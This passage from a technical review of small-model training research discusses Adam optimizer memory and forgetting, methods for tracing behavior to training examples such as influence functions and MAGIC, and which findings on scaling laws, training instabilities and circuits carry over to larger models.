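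On runs held out for the final test, the formula was correct for 4,652 of 5,088 answers, or 91.43 percent. Wang considers this a validation of the theory. However, the formula takes the actual update as input, so the program must first compute the gradient and apply Adam's rule. At that point, running the model once with the new parameters would give the exact answer. The result shows that a second-order approximation usually gets the sign right over a single step. Forecasting what a model will learn would also require predicting the updates.

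The paper's experiments also show the limits of such approximations. Wang applied updates at one eighth, one quarter, one half, three quarters and full size. Some effects grew in proportion to the update, while others levelled off, accelerated, turned back or changed sign. First- and second-order approximations worked for some of the small updates but did not reliably predict the effect of a full one. This is consistent with the 91 percent figure, because a sign is easier to predict than a value, but it makes the formula a weak basis for a general theory.

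A natural baseline is to predict that no answer will change. The paper doesn't include this baseline, but part of the comparison follows from its definition. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that each method predicts correctly.

| What happened to the answer | Wang's formula | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed correct | 87.2% | 100% |
| Became wrong | 98.9% | 0% |
| Stayed wrong | 95.9% | 100% |
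| Became correct | 84.0% | 0% |
| Average of the four | 91.5% | 50% |

The formula clearly detects changes. Its overall accuracy is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't say how many answers changed. If hardly any did, predicting no change would be right more than 91 percent of the time. The reported balanced accuracy of 92.17 percent offers a clue. This term usually means the average of the accuracy on answers that end up correct and on those that end up wrong. If so, the figures fit together only if at least about 18 percent of the answers changed, and the baseline would be right at most about 82 percent of the time. (The accuracy across all twelve usable runs is also 92.17 percent, so one figure may be a copying error.)

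The paper also omits the models' parameter counts and the formula's accuracy without the curvature term. In September 2026, its Hugging Face discussion page had only a comment by Wang and an automated list of similar papers, with no outside replication. The code and records are public, so a replication should be possible.

### Effects that take several steps to appear

In *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, Liu and Li (2026) tested local approximations more carefully. They started two branches from the same state, trained them on different batches for one update, and then used the same batches for both. They compared the branches' losses over the following steps with a linear prediction that carries the initial difference forward through the parameters and both Adam averages.

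In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Liu and Li first made only a fraction of the change to the gradient. They predicted the effect by measuring the response to even smaller changes. The prediction's typical error was about 4 percent for a sixteenth of the change and 9 percent for a quarter. For the full change, the prediction was less exact, but it gave the right direction for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases.

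They included simpler baselines in their tests on two small image classifiers. The table shows how well each method ranked full-size changes by their largest later effect, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction over all steps | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Actual effect after one step | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Size of the change in the gradient | 0.54 | 0.34 |

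A single-step test such as Wang's can miss much of what an update does. In a simplified system with a quadratic loss, Liu and Li put the initial difference into one part of the state at a time. The effect of a difference in the parameters peaked after about 6 steps, compared with 16 for one in Adam's average of gradients and 26 for one in its average of squared gradients.

The linear prediction isn't a forecast either, because it requires the future batches. To see how much those batches matter, Liu and Li constructed changes with the same immediate effect on the loss and continued training from each one with 32 different sets of batches. The changes with the largest later effects were mostly the same whatever batches followed. Approximations based on the present state recovered much of the ranking by later effect in the image classifiers, but almost none of it in the quadratic system. As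 in Truong's experiments, a state's response can be consistent but still hard to work out without branching.

In *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, Guo (2026) asked whether these delayed effects matter for practical choices. A program chose how much weight to give mathematics and code over the next eight steps of training a transformer with 0.3 million parameters. In 10 of 12 runs, the loss was lower when the program took the optimizer's memory into account than when it looked only at the immediate effect. The average improvement was 0.0005, so the effect seems real but is far too small to matter much over eight steps.

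### Old gradients and forgetting

Wang's most convincing branch experiment concerns forgetting. Wang took models that had mastered four skills and continued training them with positive feedback either spread evenly over the skills or concentrated to varying degrees on one. In all twelve seeds, the margins on the other skills shrank more as the feedback became more concentrated. With feedback on one skill only, accuracy on the others ended 39 percentage points lower than with balanced feedback. When branches returned to balanced feedback, accuracy on those skills recovered to 99.5 percent, and the models kept the favored skill. This result is hard to attribute to chance because the experiment used matched starting states, tested several degrees of concentration, and included recovery branches.

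Optimizer memory may contribute to forgetting as well. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained language models with 135 to 600 million parameters to judge the sentiment of a text, and then to sort news by topic. They kept the Adam averages when the task changed. To measure forgetting, they split the loss on the old task in two:

−ln p(correct answer) = −ln p(correct answer, given an old answer) − ln p(any old answer)

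The first part is called confusion and the second leakage. Suppose the model gives "positive", the correct answer, a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.2. Confusion is then 0.29 and leakage 0.22. If the probabilities drop to 0.09 and 0.01, confusion falls to 0.11 while leakage rises to 2.30. The model has become better at telling the two answers apart but rarely gives either. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16 of them.

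Adam averages gradients across steps, so each update can be divided into a part from the current gradient and a part from earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs, 1,664 updates in all, and used the slope of the loss to estimate how much each part changed the leakage. In every run, the earlier gradients increased the leakage overall and the current gradients reduced it. The table shows the totals for one Pythia run.

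| Source of the update | Estimated effect on leakage, in nats |
|---|---|
| Current gradient | −0.68 |
| Gradients 1–4 updates old | −0.65 |
| Gradients 5–16 updates old | +3.38 |
| Gradients at least 17 updates old | +1.84 |
| Gradients from the old task | +0.02 |

So the harm came mostly from older gradients of the new task. These still have a substantial effect, because a gradient keeps 59 percent of its initial weight in the average after five updates and 17 percent after seventeen. But the totals are sums of local approximations, so they have the same weakness as before. In another Pythia run, the total was a 0.46 fall in leakage, but leakage rose by 0.14.

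Ruscio and colleagues tested this more directly by branching runs at chosen points. In one branch, they set the average of past gradients to zero and rescaled the next update to its original size, so that at first only its direction changed. The immediate effect varied between runs. After eight updates on the new task, the reset reduced forgetting in one run and made a small improvement smaller in another. When they continued the branches for 32 steps, the reset lowered the average loss on the old task in all six runs with Adam. For Pythia, the average improvement was 0.127 nats, with less leakage but more confusion.

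A branch can also forget less because it has learned less of the new task. When Ruscio and colleagues compared the Pythia branches at equal loss on the new task instead of after equal numbers of steps, the improvement shrank to 0.026 nats at one level of loss and disappeared at another. Past gradients affect what the model retains, but at least in Pythia, most of the apparent benefit of discarding them seems to come from learning the new task more slowly.

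## Tracing what was learned to training examples

Researchers often want to know which training examples caused a language model's behavior, such as a habit of predicting the word "war". The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without some of the examples and see what changes. This requires far too much compute for a large model, but Joseph's smaller Shakespeare model trains in 51 seconds, so a researcher could retrain it a thousand times in about 14 hours.

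### Retraining without an example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example z on a test example t is

effect = L(t; trained without z) − L(t; trained with z)

where L is the loss. A positive effect means that z helped. The leave-group-out effect is the same difference for a whole set of examples.

Removing a single training example usually changes the loss far less than changing the random seed can. Suppose that removing one example raises the test loss by 0.0002, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. To estimate the effect with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If removing 100 similar examples raises the loss by 0.02, two runs with them and two without give the same relative precision.

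*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured this noise in small image classifiers. With 150 handwritten digits as training data, the average p-value of a leave-one-out effect was 0.33 when the initial weights varied and 0.025 when only the batches varied. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was 0.49 even with the same initial weights, about what one would expect if no example had any effect. This noise also makes rankings of examples unreliable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that leave-one-out scores from runs with different seeds, data orders or batch sizes had correlations below 0.15.

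A researcher can remove this noise by measuring an example's effect on one particular run. They repeat the run exactly, with the same initial weights and batches, but leave out the example's gradient. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution. The difference between the two runs is exact, but as in any branch experiment, an unrelated change might have had a similar effect, so it's worth removing a few random examples for comparison.

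To test cheaper methods against retraining, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score. They remove random groups of examples, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how seed noise lowers the correlation:

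observed correlation ≈ true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between training subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset. In their CIFAR-10 experiments λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. They estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

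### Adding up the effects of single updates

A log of the training steps allows a much cheaper estimate. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). If the step is small, the change in the test loss is roughly the test gradient times this change, so

reduction in test loss ≈ η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

When the loss gradients for a training example z and a test example t point in similar directions, an update that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on t. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimate the influence of z on t by taking the dot product of the two gradients at every step that used z, multiplying it by the learning rate, dividing by the batch size, and adding up the results. The calculation needs the learning rate, the example identifiers and the gradients, which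 the program can save during training or recompute by replaying the run.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The test example has input (1, 1) and target 1.

| Step | Training example | Its gradient | Test gradient | Estimated reduction | Actual reduction |
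|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: input (1, 0), target 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 2 | B: input (0, 1), target −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.9, −0.9) | −0.090 | −0.095 |

Training on example A lowers the test loss, while training on example B raises it. The estimates of these changes are slightly off because the loss is curved. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in test loss at each step.

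The actual reductions always add up to the total fall in the test loss, which is zero here. They therefore divide up credit rather than measure leave-one-out effects. If the training data contain ten copies of a passage, each copy can get credit even though removing one might change almost nothing.

### What later steps and Adam change

The sum also ignores what later training does to an example's effect. Suppose ten copies of A follow the first one. Each copy moves w₁ a tenth of the way toward 1, so it also shrinks the difference that the first A made by a tenth. After ten copies, only 35 percent of that difference is left. For a larger network, the corresponding estimate is

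effect ≈ η ∇L(t)ᵀ (I − ηH_last) ⋯ (I − ηH_next) ∇L(z)

with the test gradient taken at the end of training and the gradient of z at the step that used it. Each H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on one later batch, and each bracket carries the change through one later step. For a copy of A, the bracket multiplies the change in w₁ by 1 − 0.1, or 0.9.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied an approximation of this formula to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Examples from the very beginning of training strongly influenced the final model. Those from a long middle period had little influence, which then rose gradually toward the end. Selecting training data carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. This result supports the overall pattern,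 but the scores of individual examples are less trustworthy because the formula assumes plain gradient descent.

Adam spreads an example's effect over time, since only a tenth of its gradient enters the running average immediately. It also rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, which can reverse the sign of an example's estimated influence. Suppose the example's gradient is (1, 0.02) and the test gradient is (1, −1). Their dot product is 0.98, so the example seems helpful. But if past gradients were typically about 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, Adam's scaling turns the example's gradient into (1, 2). The dot product is then −1, so the example is harmful.

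In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW. To test it, they removed single examples from single steps and continued the same run. The table shows the rank correlations between its estimates and the true effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
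| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Using the right optimizer helps in every row, but the remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. This is a problem for small testbeds, which often use high learning rates. The plus-sign network used a learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the last row.

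### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older method that ignores the path of training and assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its loss. At a minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Removing z upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the gradients cancel again. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z), so

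effect ≈ ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model fits one number to ten values by minimizing half the sum of squared errors. The best fit is the average, and H is 10. If one value is 1 above the average, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 0.1, while the actual drop is about 0.111.

Neural networks rarely meet the assumptions behind influence functions. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian H has no inverse unless researchers add a correction. The formula also gives two copies of an example the same score, however far apart they appeared in training. In a small digit classifier, Wang, Song and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between influence functions and true leave-one-out effects. Influence functions may still be useful for predicting how a dataset affects the distribution of models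 across seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives them from this problem without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped.

### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC avoids most of these approximations by differentiating through training. It gives each training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its gradient. The final test loss depends on these weights through a long chain of ordinary operations, so the chain rule gives the loss's slope with respect to each weight. To predict the test loss after training without a group of examples, MAGIC subtracts the sum of their slopes from the original test loss.

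The calculation runs backward from the last training step. At each step, the program reloads the batch and the training state, including the Adam averages, and computes how each example's weight affected the test loss through that update. It then computes the gradient of the test loss with respect to the previous state. The program stores only some of the states and replays training to recover the rest. The method accounts for Adam and all later steps. Its main approximation is that the test loss changes linearly as an example's weight goes from 1 to 0.

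Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without some of its training data. When they removed random groups containing 1 percent of the data, MAGIC's predictions for a CIFAR-10 classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The comparison partly favors MAGIC, because it predicts the result of one fixed training run, while the other methods were designed to predict the average over random seeds. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removed groups grew toward 20 percent of the data.

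Each test example requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test examples at once. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes achieved this by starting from a model that had already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the scores leave out the data from those steps.

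Tracing is harder when a model is trained from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but they kept all problems that add and then multiply for testing. In a model with 86 million parameters, the slope grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backward through training. At that rate, a slope that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point value after about 20,000 steps, and the run had 30,518. About 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the slope's size prevented this, but the scores' correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, too low to distinguish from chance with twelve retrainings each.

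Scores computed over short stretches of training worked much better. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues computed scores over 100 steps from each of four checkpoints. The typical correlation was 0.86 for one checkpoint and at least 0.99 for the other three. Gradient products from a single checkpoint had correlations near zero, though this is a cruder method than summing them over every step.

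Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations of at most 0.09. Patterns across whole types of data were more consistent. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested these types by deleting blocks and continuing training from the point where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. They deleted the same number of blocks in each version and averaged the results over three seeds.

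| Removed from training | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples clearly mattered, but they were also the only data in the same format as the test. Without them, the model may have done worse because it hadn't learned the format, rather than because it hadn't learned the arithmetic.

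### Recording every gradient on WikiText2

Robert Krzyzanowski's 2023 *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an early experiment that looked for patterns in the gradients without starting from a test example. It used three-layer transformers with 12.2 million parameters, trained on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The program saved each example's contribution to every update, which took 882 gigabytes even without the embedding and output matrices. Separating the contributions was simple because the models were trained with plain gradient descent, where each update is a sum of the examples' gradients. With Adam, part of each update would have come from earlier batches.

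Krzyzanowski kept only the largest parameter changes at each step and collected the passages responsible for them. For each parameter, a program searched for words more common in these passages than in the whole dataset. Many of the large changes belonged to the same few neurons, so Krzyzanowski switched from analyzing single parameters to analyzing neurons.

One neuron in the last layer changed sharply when the model trained on passages containing "war". The model predicted "war" in 232 cases, either with the neuron on or with it off, and switching it off changed the prediction in 56 percent of them. In the published examples, the model predicted "war" only with the neuron off, so the neuron had been suppressing the word there. It was not among the ten most or ten least active neurons for "war", so activity alone would not have identified it. But switching it off also affected many words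 that the gradients had not linked to it, including "poem" and "brigade".

The method flagged 46 neurons, and 23 of them had at least a partial link to particular words. That is about 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons, and all 23 were in the last layer. The method found nothing useful in the attention heads. It looked only at large changes, so it would also miss anything the model learned through small changes to many neurons. Krzyzanowski settled on the rule for selecting words after several other rules had picked out mostly very common or very rare words, which makes the successes somewhat less convincing. Switching off a neuron shows that it affects a word, but only retraining without the flagged passages would show that they gave the neuron this role.

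Krzyzanowski later received a grant through Manifund, a funding platform, to trace induction heads to their training data, at about $80 per run. The project ran into an engineering bottleneck, and Krzyzanowski moved on to other work.

### Influence that changes during training

A single score for a training example can hide how its effect changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" initially improved the network's performance on "sparrow", because both are animals, but worsened it once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. A score summed over the whole run could be close to zero even though the example mattered at both stages.

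They measured influence by making small random changes to the parameters around a checkpoint, much as Hoogland and colleagues did for the local learning coefficient. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, training on one should help with the other. Leave-one-out retraining gave similarly shaped curves. They also tried removing examples only for short periods, and the effect was largest when they did so at the predicted peak.

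In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier work had found a similar rise and fall in the induction circuit. Lee, Smith and colleagues also tested the timing directly by giving repeated patterns extra weight at different points in a small language model's training. Adding the weight as the circuit began to form sped up the formation of induction heads much more than adding it earlier.

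### Tracing induction heads to text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads directly to training examples. They used an influence function restricted to one attention head's parameters and replaced the test loss with a measure of how well that head performs induction. They applied this method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, covering the period of training in which the heads form.

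The highest-scoring passages were very repetitive and included mathematical markup, computer code, database records and strings of repeated nonsense. To check the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the models. When they ignored the gradients of the top passages, at most 10 percent of the data, induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated these passages, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random passages had little effect, so the retraining is much better evidence than the influence scores alone that the repetitive passages help induction heads form.

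The retrained models eventually reached similar induction scores, though, so the passages mainly affected when the heads formed. Induction still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 percent of the examples during the critical period. It therefore makes little sense to look for a few examples that caused the induction heads. Copying helps prediction in many kinds of text, and the repetitive passages contain more opportunities to copy per token.

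Chen and colleagues also had a language model write programs that generate text with patterns similar to those in a model's top passages. Adding text based on the 14-million-parameter model's top passages raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent across the four model sizes. In the largest model, this text raised the scores more than text based on that model's own top passages.

These interventions also changed how well the models used context in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but repetitive text might improve both separately, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. Their method measures only a passage's direct effect on the head under study, so it misses any contribution the passage makes to induction by training the earlier head in the circuit.

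## Which small-scale findings hold in larger models

Chen and colleagues' synthetic text, based on a model with 14 million parameters, also strengthened the induction heads of a model eleven times as large. This is an example of scale transfer, where a finding in a small model also holds in a much larger one. Researchers hope to transfer findings about how the loss falls with size, which training failures to expect, which circuits form and when, and what a model will be able to do. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Few of the comparisons below go beyond five billion parameters, while some open models have hundreds of billions.

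### Predicting the loss of a larger model

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models grow and train on more text. The usual form is

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit the five constants to small runs and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

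Earlier studies found that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the cause was poor tuning, not small size. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. At each size they tried many random settings of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and used the best results to fit the law.

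| Configurations tried per size | What the fit looked like |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many tries because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 percent chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and about a 73 percent chance at the larger. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. These numbers depend on the width of the search, which covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. Someone who starts from sensible defaults should need fewer tries.

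Lourie and colleagues also estimated an effective number of hyperparameters, γ. Near the optimum, the share of configurations within δ of the best loss is roughly proportional to δ^(γ/2). γ is much like the local learning coefficient, but for hyperparameters instead of weights. Halving δ leaves a quarter of the configurations if γ is 4, and 71 percent if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell toward 1 as the models grew.

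Other choices had less effect on whether a law was visible. Different ways of counting parameters gave similar results. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98 percent, but a rough law was visible even without this step.

Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of E varied widely. Two invented laws, 2 + 2.6/N^0.35 and 1.5 + 2.93/N^0.24, show how this can happen. Here N is in millions, the first term is E, and the data term is left out.

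| Parameters | 4 million | 12 million | 34 million | 268 million | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, E = 2 | 3.60 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.37 | 2.05 |
| Loss, E = 1.5 | 3.60 | 3.11 | 2.76 | 2.27 | 1.68 |

Measurements up to 34 million parameters could hardly distinguish these laws, yet at 100 billion they differ by 0.37.

### Could small runs have settled an old question?

The original 2017 transformer applied normalization after adding each component's output to the residual stream, which is called post-norm. Researchers later moved normalization to each component's input, which is called pre-norm, and the field took nearly three years to settle on it. Lourie and colleagues asked whether small experiments could have led researchers to pre-norm sooner.

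The comparison covered about 510 post-norm configurations at each of 4 and 34 million parameters and 128 at 134 million, plus 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By this measure, the whole comparison took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters, most of it at 134 million.

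Pre-norm reached lower losses at the sizes tested and became easier to tune as the models grew, while many post-norm configurations still ended at a second, higher level of loss. The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm beyond the tested sizes if each architecture had its own E, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the laws were most reliable.

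That judgment is sensible, but they already knew the right answer. Someone who expected post-norm to perform better could have relied on the other fit. A question that experiments on large models hadn't yet settled would be a harder test of the method.

The method also applies only to changes in the model. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their losses are equal, whatever their size or architecture. In their case study, accuracy on several multiple-choice tests followed the same trend for both architectures. This relationship doesn't hold when the data changes. A model trained on children's stories can have a very low loss on stories and still be unable to write code. Small runs can therefore help to choose an architecture, but this method can't show which dataset would be best for a large model. This is a serious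 limitation for testbeds because many of their experiments are designed to test what models learn from particular training examples.

### Tuning and what a small run shows

If good configurations are rare in small models, an untuned small run may show the training dynamics of a bad configuration, not of small models in general. This is an inference, because Lourie and colleagues measured final losses, not how circuits or abilities developed.

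In experiments on modular addition, changing the learning rate and weight decay changed the delay before generalization by a factor of up to 41. A long plateau in one run may therefore reflect its settings as much as the task. Researchers may choose such settings deliberately because they make a gradual process easier to see, but observing the process under those settings doesn't show that a large, well-tuned model would go through it too.

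Running a hundred configurations of Joseph's smaller Shakespeare model would take about 85 minutes. If circuits form in the same order in all the best runs, that order is less likely to be an accident of one learning rate.

Formulas from larger models can't simply replace a hyperparameter search on small models. Step Law (2025) predicts the best peak learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and training tokens. Its developers fitted it to models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on *nanoGPT*-style models trained on TinyStories. The main fit used 815 runs of models with about 0.25 to 2 million parameters.

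| | Step Law | Refitted to small models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307 | 0.0985 N^−0.508 D^0.238 |
| Batch size, in tokens | 0.58 D^0.571 | 0.00036 D^0.931 |

In small models, power laws still described the best settings well, and the best batch size depended on the amount of data but not on model size. However, Step Law's constants did not transfer to these models. For a model with a million parameters trained on 134 million tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.030, while the best one was 0.0084. It typically overestimated the best learning rate by a factor of four.

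Model size may not explain all of this difference. Extrapolated to 59 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, the refitted formula gives a learning rate of 0.0018, about half the 0.0037 that Step Law gives, even though Step Law was fitted at that size. The true relationship may bend somewhere between 2 and 59 million parameters, or the simple stories, small vocabulary and shorter warm-up may account for part of the gap. Romanyukov and colleagues also used only one seed. Their advice to divide Step Law's learning rate by four is a reasonable starting point for a TinyStories model, but it shouldn't replace a search on other data.

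### Reproducing the training failures of large models

Two training failures first noticed in very large models also occur in small ones at high learning rates (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*).

One training problem occurs when the attention scores grow until each position puts nearly all its weight on a single other position. Researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters and solved it by normalizing the queries and keys before taking their dot product. The same fix worked in small models, and it allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3.

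In the other instability, the output logits drift toward very negative values late in training. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the drift. The known fix is to add a small penalty to the loss, 0.0001 · (ln Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Wortsman and colleagues saw the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and the penalty prevented it.

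"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" also predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at a learning rate of 0.01 unless its queries and keys were normalized. Every earlier run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed, and extrapolating this score to larger models suggested that the 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that level. The model did fail when it was trained. This is some of the best evidence for scale transfer, because the prediction was made before the test and could have been wrong.

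The same approach uncovered a less familiar problem with Adam, which divides by √s plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about the size of this constant. If √s is also 10⁻⁸, the constant halves the update. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, whereas Lourie and colleagues found them less sensitive to hyperparameters. These results may seem to conflict partly because the two groups measured sensitivity differently. Wortsman and colleagues trained at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaged how far each final loss was above the best. Large models start to fail at lower learning rates than small ones, so more of this range is bad for them. Lourie and colleagues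 varied seven hyperparameters, included much lower learning rates, and counted how many configurations came close to the best. A large model could have a wide region of good settings and still fail badly outside it. This explanation is incomplete, because a method that kept the best learning rate the same across sizes did not reduce the sensitivity that Wortsman and colleagues measured. Applying both measures to the same models would help explain the difference.

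These proxies cover gradual failures but not sudden spikes in the loss. Spikes appeared later in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released additional seeds for Pythia. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 runs with smaller models had spikes, so training only the smaller sizes would have given no warning.

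van der Wal and colleagues then asked whether statistics of the smaller models' weights could identify the two bad runs. They used the smaller models to define five training states and counted how many checkpoints each large run spent in each state. With states from the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models, these counts explained at least 96 percent of the variation in the large runs' final accuracy. With states from the 14-million-parameter model, they explained 18 percent. The high figures are less impressive than they look, since the formula had several coefficients to fit to ten runs, two of which were very different from the rest. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute.

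### Circuits across model sizes

Researchers have compared circuits most closely in the Pythia models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

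The main types of component were similar across model sizes and appeared at similar points in training. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the correct name formed between 2 and 8 billion. Tests also suggested that models with 160 million or more parameters used the same general algorithm for indirect object identification. The 70-million-parameter model never learned this task.

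The details transferred less well to larger models, which generally used more components for the same task. The smallest model that learned the name task lacked one type of head found in the others. The function of individual heads also changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. A finding such as "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" may therefore not hold later in training, let alone in a larger model.

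The agreement in timing is also less exact than it sounds, because Pythia's checkpoints around this period are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If a head formed at 1.2 billion tokens in one model and at 2 billion in another, it would first appear at the 2.1-billion-token checkpoint in both. Some of the changes in circuit size could also come from the tool that Tigges and colleagues used, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which missed about two fifths of the connections in Tan and colleagues' planted circuits.

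General measures of development provide mixed evidence that small-scale findings hold in larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues used probes to track seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Some agreement is expected because any two curves that start low and then rise will correlate. The researchers also joined the curves for all seven tasks before comparing model sizes, so the correlations would be high if the same tasks were easy for every model.

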